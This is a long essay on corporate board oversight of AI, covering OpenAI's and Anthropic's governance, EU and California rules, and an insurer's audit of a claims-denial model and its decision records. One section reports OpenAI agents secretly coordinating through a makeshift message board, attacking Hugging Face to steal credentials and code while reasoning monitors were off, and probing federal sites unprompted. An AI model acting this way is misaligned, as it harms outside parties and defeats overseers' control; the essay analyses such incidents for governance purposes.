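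Christiano's arrival should make it harder for management to impress the committee with technical detail. He has also been unusually blunt for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

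Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough or has enough help. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Before Christiano joined, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. Two directors appointed in 2026 run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. A Delaware court would not necessarily disqualify a director for being a customer. In the Facebook case, Netflix's purchases of advertising did not persuade the court that a director lacked independence. Shared directors also learn more about the business than outsiders would. But a nonprofit that exists partly to restrain a company gains little from having a separate board if the same people sit on both.

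### What reached the committee before the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the attack, according to Not For Private Gain's account of OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. AI agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating through an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June the staff handling the problem linked suspicious activity to a test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

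About 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the break-in public. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning were not running on those tests.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. If engineers treated each one as a technical fault and fixed it, the directors may not have heard about them. Delaware courts would then have trouble finding a red flag, because the second Boeing ruling requires a warning that reached the directors. The committee's authority to halt a release would not have helped either, because nobody was proposing a release.

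A reporting rule might have helped more than a stronger veto. The committee could require staff to tell its chair within 24 hours whenever a model in testing gains access it should not have. Boeing's later system had a similar requirement for serious safety events. Many reports would be minor, but a technically trained member could have asked why isolated agents were talking to each other. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

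The committee also depends on how management organises safety work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The company said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in different teams hold separate responsibilities, so the committee needs someone to combine their findings, and an executive currently does this.

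### Who paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI slowed or stopped its work several times over the following months. It first halted development in July, after the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the attack, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later.

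In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

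On 28 September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns that the company's researchers had raised.

The public record therefore attributes both the training pause and the delay, which Jain explained, to OpenAI. It doesn't identify who made the final decision in either case, and it documents no role for the Safety and Security Committee or either board. The directors may still have been involved, because Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee often delays a model just by asking questions, and an outsider would probably see such a delay as management's own choice.

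Both explanations are plausible. If managers stopped on their own initiative, OpenAI's internal safeguards worked on this occasion without the board, but if the committee pressed them to stop, its independence matters more than its critics think. The agreements with the attorneys general require the business to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and OpenAI could use it to say which explanation is right. Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to describe when the committee used its powers.

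OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the delay, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for results. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. This would give directors more evidence to judge, and a committee could approve or reject the argument before training continued, when stopping would still prevent an accident like the one in July. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make rigorous for AI.

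### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, so its directors may hold back a profitable model to protect the public. Anthropic has pointed out that this legal form permits them to do this but does not require it. The public cannot elect, remove or sue the directors. Shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the different interests, but under Delaware law only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less.

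Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, five trustees with no financial interest in the company held a special class of stock that let them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They also received notice of certain major corporate actions. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, and the trustees elect their successors. Anthropic expected the trustees to make sure that the people running the company had reason to examine future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first, but not to intervene in daily business.

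Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the voting arrangement in the filing. The trust elects a majority of the board, and trustees may not directly hold company stock. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

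New investors will therefore have very little say. Even voting together, all the other shareholders would have only 49.9% of the vote. This protects the company from investors who want faster releases, but a founder's voting power may one day have little to do with how much she stands to lose if the company does badly.

Stock exchange rules will require Anthropic to have an independent audit committee, with a short grace period after listing, but they don't require a committee on AI safety. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then had to show the decision and the evidence to the board and the trust before going ahead. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust. Much as at OpenAI, managers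 made the decisions and directors had an opportunity to object. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

### Does the trust have real power?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, questioned the trust's power in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024). Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but not how large that supermajority had to be. The trust might therefore be able to act only in ways the stockholders accepted.

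Anthropic had anticipated part of this. It called the trust an experiment and thought it unwise to make an untested structure impossible to correct. That is a fair reason for allowing amendments, and the supermajorities required for them were to rise as the trust gained power. The problem remains, though, because investors may most want to change the trust when it is working as intended.

If the founders' share counts in a vote to amend the trust, outside investors cannot reach any majority without the founders. That would better protect the trust from investors but make it more dependent on the seven founders, some of whom run the company it is supposed to check. According to Fortune, the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

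The trustees' powers may also be too limited, even if nobody weakens them. The trustees choose directors but don't vote on releases. If they thought a model unsafe, they would have to persuade the board or replace some of its members, which could take longer than the release itself. Supporters can reply that electing a majority of the board is the strongest power shareholders normally have, and that directors will usually consider the views of the trustees who appointed them without being pressed. Both sides could well be right, because the trust may be a weak check on one hurried decision but still have a strong influence on the company's direction over several years.

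OpenAI's committee can stop a particular release, but most of the nonprofit's directors are also directors of the business. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company's financial interests but less directly involved in release decisions.

### METR's review and what directors are told

No matter how a company chooses its directors, they mostly learn about its models from the people who build them. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed how much this reliance can matter.

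Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report understated this acceleration.

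The difference matters to a board because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A director who relied on the August report might have thought there was more time to prepare. If progress has doubled in speed, a board that meets quarterly now has to deal with as much change between meetings as it previously would have in six months.

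METR's finding doesn't show that anyone misled the board. Anthropic's directors may have seen more than the report contained, and an honest team can underestimate a trend that is hard to measure. Delaware law would probably protect directors who relied on the report in good faith, but that wouldn't protect the public if the report is wrong.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting in a reviewer who then criticised it. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. Outside readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning, but a board could, because the company has no competitive reason to hide the evidence from its own directors. A reviewer like METR should report directly and in full to the board before management edits anything.

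### Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

The large technology companies that also develop frontier models have assigned AI oversight to committees of their conventional boards. Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees its responsible AI programme. Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee handles the company's major risks in general, and Meta uses its privacy and product committee.

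None of these companies has an outside body like Anthropic's trust or a nonprofit parent like OpenAI's. Founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so other shareholders could not force either board to slow down or speed up. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, as usual, so a director who wanted to hold back a model that looked safe but still worried her would have to argue that releasing it might hurt the company in the long run. That argument would often be reasonable, and the business judgment rule would protect her.

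These companies do benefit from having other businesses. A company that earns most of its money from advertising or office software can postpone a model without endangering itself, while a developer that sells little else may find the same delay much harder to bear. But the committee also has to divide its attention between model releases and everything else the company does.

### What Europe and California require

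Two recent sets of rules affect who is responsible for safety within AI developers. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models.

Developers that sign the chapter agree to clearly divide responsibility for severe risks. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the process for managing those risks. Managers who run research or products are responsible for the risks that their work creates. At least one senior executive, who may not also run the activities that produce the risk, supports and monitors the process. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, gives the overseers assurance that the process is adequate. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and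 computing power.

The code also covers risk culture, meaning how employees behave when safety conflicts with other aims. Under the code, leaders should set the tone, staff should be able to challenge decisions, and incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking. The code suggests signs to look for, such as anonymous surveys in which employees report feeling able to raise concerns. Such surveys would give directors information that management has not selected, provided management doesn't summarise the results for them.

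OpenAI has assigned the European oversight role to the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. This gives regulators an identifiable body within the EU, although OpenAI trains its models elsewhere in the group. The Irish board can ask for reports and might refuse to offer a model in Europe, but it is much less likely to have the authority or information to stop a training run in California. OpenAI sends material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which may not mean that either must approve them.

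California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, how it reviews safety evidence before it deploys a model or uses one extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model evades oversight. The law does not require boards to approve any of this.

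Under SB 53, however, a developer that ignores a safety commitment in its published framework may be breaking California law, whereas before the act it would mainly have broken a promise. Directors who know about the violation and do nothing risk a finding of bad faith. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for a large developer, but directors cannot lawfully choose to violate the act and pay the penalty.

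The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53 and the European code, is weaker than its older *Preparedness Framework*. For example, the older policy requires OpenAI to work with outside evaluators, while the newer one only allows it. OpenAI says it will keep using both, and that the older policy sometimes goes beyond the law. The concern is still reasonable, because OpenAI has designated only the newer document as its framework under SB 53. A committee that wants a safeguard to hold under commercial pressure should ask which document contains it.

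SB 53 also gives directors a source of information besides management. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers and violations anonymously. They must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

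## How can a governance committee judge whether an AI process meets fiduciary standards?

Directors can learn a lot about an AI system from employee reports and outside reviewers, but someone still has to decide whether the company's way of using it is good enough. No court will decide that in advance. Fiduciary duty applies to people, so Delaware judges examine what the directors knew and did, and nobody can certify that a claims model or hiring tool complies with it.

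A governance committee can ask whether the process around an AI system lets directors meet their duty to learn the material facts, act in good faith and respond to warnings. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Matera expects courts to look for a sustained effort to understand the system's role, for validation and periodic review, and for a working channel that brings problems to the board. Validation means that people who did not build the system test whether it works as intended for its actual use.

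The committee has to judge separately whether directors could show that they oversaw the system and whether the system treats people properly. A system can keep breaking insurance law even if the process passes on all the points above, and it can happen to be accurate even if the board never asked about it. The legal standard for oversight is the easier one to meet, and in the SolarWinds case two committees and a single briefing were enough.

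### Eight things to ask for

The governance committee can write the review and have the committee that oversees the decision, such as an insurer's risk committee, carry it out. Each of the eight steps requires evidence, and each has a common substitute that the committee should not accept.

| Step | What would satisfy the committee | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | A page stating what the system may and may not do, with the signature of an executive who can switch it off | A supplier's brochure |
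| Legal review | A memo from lawyers outside the business unit, naming the laws that apply and any open questions | "Legal has signed off" |
| Independent validation | A test on the company's own recent cases, with errors counted by type and by group of customers | The supplier's accuracy figure |
| Human review | The share of known errors that reviewers catch, and the time they spend on each file | A rule that a person approves every decision |
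| Monitoring for decline | Error rates over time, against a limit that the company chose in advance | A dashboard that nobody has to act on |
| Complaints | Complaints and appeals traced to the system, with the share that succeeded | A low number of complaints |
| Escalation | A real incident or a rehearsal, with the hours it took to reach someone who could stop the system | A flow chart |
| Renewed approval | A date in the minutes after which the system stops unless the committee approves it again | Approval until further notice |

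A statement of purpose matters because staff can drift into using a system for a task it was never tested on. An insurer might buy a model to sort claims by urgency, and a year later its claims staff might be refusing the claims ranked least urgent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for AI in November 2026 that addresses this problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person may have to review or suspend it.

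How thoroughly a committee should review an AI system depends on what could go wrong. OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and how closely people supervise it, not by how advanced it is. A simple rule-following program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Directors can compare systems this way without technical training.

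The committee needs the legal memo early, because the law requires a person to make some decisions, however accurate the model is. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to make any decision that care is medically unnecessary. A health insurer there breaks the law if it lets a model make that decision alone, even if every refusal is medically right.

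Validation is hardest for refusals. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing new guidance from three federal bank regulators, mentions two parts of validation: checking that a model's design makes sense for its purpose, and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. The comparison works well for approved loans, because the lender can see whether borrowers repay. But nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an insurer's files don't show which claims were wrongly refused. Someone has to draw a random sample of refusals and decide them again.

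Monitoring should cover rare but severe errors as well as average performance, as the OCC's framework also suggests. A claims system could be right 99.9% of the time and still wrongly refuse an urgent transplant every month.

A small number of complaints is weak evidence that a system works. KFF, a health policy research group, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of their denied in-network claims in 2023. A committee can learn more from the share of appeals that succeed, and from whether the refusal letter explains how to appeal, than from the number of appeals.

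A rehearsal is better evidence that escalation works than any written procedure. Staff can simulate a fault on a Friday afternoon and measure how long it takes for someone with authority to switch the system off.

Without an expiry date on its approval, a system keeps running until somebody objects. Renewal need not be annual. The OCC told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. Yearly renewal would suit a model that denies medical care, while a tool that drafts routine letters could go longer between renewals. A major new version from the supplier should end the approval early, because the committee approved the old version.

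### Which published standards support these steps, and are they in force?

Nearly all these steps appear in published standards. Several of those standards changed in 2026, so a company should check the date of any version its policies cite.

The most general guide is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary document from the US standards institute. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Mapping adds to the statement of purpose by having a company work out whom a system could affect before measuring its accuracy. In August 2026, 1.0 was still the published version, but NIST was revising it. The White House had told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that relies on the framework for its bias tests should write those tests into its own policy, since anti-discrimination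 law applies whatever the revised version contains.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for managing AI across an organisation. It requires regular internal audits, reviews by top management and assessments of how a system may affect people. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, but directors could easily read too much into the certificate because it covers only the company's management system. A certified company can still have an inaccurate claims model and directors who never ask about it.

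The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* contains the most pointed questions. Prosecutors use it to decide whether to charge a company and how severely to treat it. Under questions on AI added in September 2024, they may ask what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess its AI, whether controls limit the AI to its intended purpose, and how quickly the company can detect and correct decisions that conflict with the company's values. The question about the baseline is the most useful addition, because a committee can't judge an AI's error rate well without knowing how often people made the same mistake.

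On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance to banks on model risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance, so some internal policies probably still cite it. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that help detect money laundering.

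The April guidance covers validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside suppliers, but directors have reasons not to rely on it too heavily. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own.

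The OCC's November framework mostly covers those newer systems. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term that follows an executive order and includes ordinary software. The framework groups sixteen topics under six headings and adds internal audit and independent challenge, in which someone outside the project tests the evidence. Morrison Foerster point out that it creates no new regulatory expectations for banks, though it shows directors what an examiner may ask. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners.

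The main American guidance for insurers is a model bulletin adopted in December 2023 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for their AI systems, and senior managers should answer for it to the board or a board committee. The bulletin also encourages contracts that give insurers the right to audit their suppliers. Without that right, independent validation may be impossible. The bulletin applies only in states that have adopted it, and about half had done so by 2025.

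Singapore's guidelines are broader in scope than those of the US bank regulators, covering all forms of AI and all financial institutions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued them on 7 October 2026, but they are not yet in effect. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that boards and senior managers should make clear who is accountable and decide how much AI risk the institution will accept. They have until October 2027 to arrange oversight and risk management, and until October 2028 to put controls in place over each system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The authority plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI.

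Older summaries of the Singapore rules can mislead. For example, Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), published in February, describes the November 2025 draft. For practical detail, institutions can use a handbook that a consortium of 24 financial firms developed with the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* lists the handbook's 17 considerations, which begin with the accountability of the board and senior management.

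### An insurer that denies 20,000 claims a year

Suppose an insurer's model proposes 20,200 denials in a year. Staff look at every one and overturn 200, so 20,000 customers receive a denial. Management tells the committee that a person reviewed each case and disagreed with the model only 1% of the time.

That could mean the model is excellent, but it could equally mean that the model is poor and the reviewers approve almost everything. The committee therefore asks for an independent audit. Examiners from outside the claims department draw 400 denials at random and decide each claim again from the original documents. They find that 28 of the denials, or 7%, were wrong.

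For a sample of 400, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 400), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 4.5% and 9.5%. Across 20,000 denials, the best estimate is that 1,400 people did not get money the insurer owed them, with a probable range of 900 to 1,900.

The audit also helps estimate how many wrong denials the reviewers catch. If all 200 of their reversals were right, the model proposed about 1,600 wrong denials and the reviewers caught one in eight, or between 10% and 18% allowing for the margin of error. The reviews lowered the share of denials that were wrong from about 7.9% to 7%. If some of the reversals were mistakes, the reviewers caught even fewer wrong denials.

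The committee should conclude that human review is not protecting customers and stop accepting "a person approves every denial" as reassurance. But it can't yet conclude that the model is worse than people, because nobody has audited the denials that examiners made before the insurer bought the model. Perhaps 10% of those were wrong, and prosecutors may ask about that baseline. The audit also can't show whether the model is unfair to a particular group, because dividing 28 errors by age or race leaves only a handful in each category.

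The finding also changes the directors' legal position. Their earlier figure was reassuring, but they now know that the insurer is probably refusing more than a thousand valid claims a year. In many states, wrongful refusals break insurance law if they are frequent enough to amount to a general business practice, and leaving the system unchanged after this audit would make such a practice easier to prove.

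The committee should next ask what the 28 errors have in common. Suppose 19 of them involve one type of treatment, which accounts for 80 of the 400 sampled denials. The error rate for that treatment is about 24%, against 3% for everything else. The insurer could stop using the model for that treatment at once and reopen the year's 4,000 denials of it, which should turn up about 950 of the 1,400 people. At half an hour a file, this would take 2,000 hours. Reopening all 20,000 denials would take 10,000 hours, and the committee should ask management to justify any decision not to reopen them all.

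The committee should also ask about the reviewers' working conditions. Even capable reviewers would let most errors through if they had only three minutes for each file, or if their manager questioned every reversal but never an approval.

Finally, the committee should order another audit after the repairs and choose the sample size in advance. If a second sample of 400 contained 20 errors instead of 28, the difference could easily be chance, though management would probably present it as progress. A sample of 1,600 would halve the margin of error, to about 1.2 percentage points.

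### How often do people accept wrong machine advice?

The insurer's reviewers may not be unusually careless. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

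Hiring experiments show a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with recommendations from simulated AI systems. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased system. When the system favoured one race, they chose that race's candidates up to 90% of the time.

The participants in these experiments knew that no patient or applicant depended on them. People might take more care at work, but they might also take less, because a reviewer who has approved two hundred correct denials in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. About 8% of the model's proposals at the insurer were wrong, compared with nearly a quarter of the suggestions in the mammography experiment.

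Adding a person to an AI process can make decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. An insurer should therefore use reviewers where they can get information the model lacks, for example by phoning the patient's doctor.

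It also seems to help if people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that forced people to do this. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but they liked those designs least. An insurer would lose most of the savings from the model if its staff decided all 20,200 claims from scratch, but they could decide a random tenth that way and compare the results. The insurer could also plant known errors in the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch, provided that someone removes the planted cases before any letters go out.

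### Would the reviews become box-ticking?

A company can produce eight documents for every AI system, file them and change nothing. The law gives directors only a modest reason to do better. Matera warns that adopting AI without real inquiry or documented review may make directors appear to have abandoned their duties. That is a good reason to hold reviews, but a judge who sees only the minutes may have trouble telling a careful review from a perfunctory one.

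Directors can better judge whether a committee's AI reviews are more than a formality by asking what the reviews have changed. If the committee has approved 40 systems and never stopped, narrowed or delayed one, staff may be rejecting weak systems before they reach the committee. Staff should then be able to name a few that they rejected. If they can't, the reviews are probably a formality.

A target for overturning denials can make the problem worse. Suppose the insurer learns that about 8% of proposed denials are wrong and tells its reviewers to overturn 8%. The reviewers could meet the target by overturning 1,616 denials at random, but only about 128 of those reversals would be right, fewer than the 200 correct reversals they made before. A target for catching planted errors would be much harder to game.

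The committee's time is also limited. Reviewing 40 systems at half an hour each takes 20 hours, which would probably fill most of its meetings for the year. The board would do better to have the committee review the two or three most dangerous systems in full and spot-check the rest.

### Can directors judge a model they do not understand?

Directors can do most of the review without understanding how the model works. The insurer's committee could discover that reviewers catch one error in eight without knowing whether the model was a neural network or a page of rules. Directors are used to questions about who is responsible, how many customers were wrongly refused and what happened to the last complaint.

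Directors are less able to judge whether a validation tested the right thing. Trans Union's directors never asked that question about Romans's study. A validator might test an insurer's claims model on last year's customers when the insurer has since begun to cover a much older group. The report would be accurate about the customers it tested, and a director with no training in statistics might not notice that the test left out the older group.

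The committee can reduce this risk by meeting the validator without management present and asking what result would have made her fail the system. If she can't name one, the test could not have blocked the system. She should also explain how the test cases differ from the system's current customers. For the most dangerous systems, a second validator is probably worth the cost. If a supplier refuses to let anyone test its model on the insurer's own claims, the committee has no good basis for approving the model.

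## What should a record of an AI-assisted decision contain, and how far can it be trusted?

The directors of a health insurer can find out why its claims system refused a patient's claim only if someone stored the right information at the time. That information has three layers. The lowest is the decision record, which software writes each time the system handles a claim. The middle layer is management's record of the system as a whole, which covers who approved it, what staff warned about and what anyone repaired. The top layer is the board's minutes and papers. An insurer that refuses 20,000 claims a year will have at least 20,000 decision records, perhaps a few dozen entries in management's record, and four or five committee discussions.

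Directors can't read 20,000 records, but they also can't learn the reason for one patient's refusal from a page of minutes. The layers of records are useful mainly if people can move from one to the next.

### Following a director's question down

Suppose a director on the insurer's risk committee reads in the July papers that patients won 60% of their appeals over refused rehabilitation stays last quarter, up from 30% the quarter before. She asks why. The papers contain only the percentages, so the chief medical officer checks management's record and finds two relevant entries. On 1 April the insurer installed version 3.2 of its supplier's model. On 8 June the appeals team warned that the new version seemed to be missing evidence, and three days later a manager closed the warning as "normal variation".

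Staff then pull the decision records for the 60 refusals that patients overturned. In 41 of them, the patient's file was longer than 40 pages, and the model had received only the first 40. Nobody at the insurer had noticed that the new version of the model had a shorter limit on file length.

The answer then goes back up to managers and the committee. Managers reopen the warning, fix the limit and search for every other refused claim that had a long file. The committee's minutes record the cause, the number of patients affected and the date by which the insurer will have reviewed their claims.

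This works only because the layers share identifiers. The board paper names the system, management's record lists its versions and dates, and each decision record includes a version number. Management's record is probably the easiest to neglect, because software fills in the decision records and a company secretary looks after the board papers. Without management's record, the committee would have learned about the page limit but not that staff had raised the problem a month earlier and a manager had dismissed it.

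### A specimen record for a denied claim

The table gives one of those 41 records, for an invented patient, with the use of each field.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Claim 20713, decided 12 May 2026, 09:16 | Which letter and appeal belong to this decision, and whether the insurer met its deadlines |
| The system's role | Recommends; a licensed doctor decides | Whether the insurer used the system as its approval allowed |
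| Version and settings | Version 3.2, installed 1 April; recommends denial at scores above 0.80 | Which other patients the same fault could have affected |
| Information on file | 63 pages | What the insurer knew |
| Information the model received | Pages 1–40 | Whether the model had the evidence that mattered |
| Rule applied | Policy clause 7.4: pays for a rehabilitation stay if outpatient therapy has failed | Whether the refusal follows from the contract |
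| Original output | Deny, score 0.86 | What the system recommended before anyone edited it |
| Model's stated reason | "No evidence that outpatient therapy failed" | What the doctor read, and a claim to check against the file |
| Human review | Dr R. accepted; file open for 95 seconds; no pages viewed | Whether a person really reviewed the case |
| Action | Denial letter sent 12 May, with appeal instructions | What the insurer told the patient |
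| Outcome | Appeal succeeded 23 June: page 52 describes eight weeks of failed therapy; insurer paid $18,400 | Whether the decision was right |
| Fault and repair | Fault 311, page limit; repaired 30 July | Whether anyone acted on the error |
| Changes to this record | Later entries added; none overwritten | Whether someone rewrote the history |

A company can easily merge the two rows about information into one, but then it cannot discover this fault. A record that listed only "patient's medical file" as the input would suggest that the model had read page 52 and misjudged it. The insurer might then have spent months retraining the model, when it only had to supply the rest of the file.

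Filling in the row for outcomes also takes some effort, because the appeal happens weeks later and usually in a different department. If nobody adds the result to the decision record, the insurer can't tell how many of its refusals were mistakes.

### What the law requires companies to log

The best-known legal duties to keep such logs are in the European Union's AI Act, though they do not yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the companies that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless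 other law provides otherwise.

The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses of AI listed in the act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) voted to postpone them. The amendments are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the new date is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include all three logging articles. High-risk systems built into products have until 2028. A transitional rule generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly.

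An insurer that used the act as a specification for its records would keep rather poor ones. Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For a lending model, it leaves open whether the log must include what the model recommended or who reviewed the recommendation. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough, since a patient's appeal and lawsuit can easily take longer. The act may not even cover the claim in the specimen, because Annex III includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance but does not clearly include a private insurer's use of AI to refuse a claim.

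The United States has no general law on logging AI decisions, but some industry and state rules apply to them. Federal lending rules generally require lenders to keep applications, and the information used to judge them, for 25 months after telling applicants the result. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication for people who handle electronic evidence, advises companies to use the European delay to prepare their logging and record retention.

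### Why a model's stated reason is weak evidence

In the specimen, the model's reason fit the 40 pages it received but not the patient's file. A reviewer can catch that error by reading the file. A reason that is accurate but had little to do with the decision is much harder to catch.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the factors that produced the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that mattered, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Either kind can still read well. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes an unfaithful explanation as "a paper trail decoupled from the actual driver".

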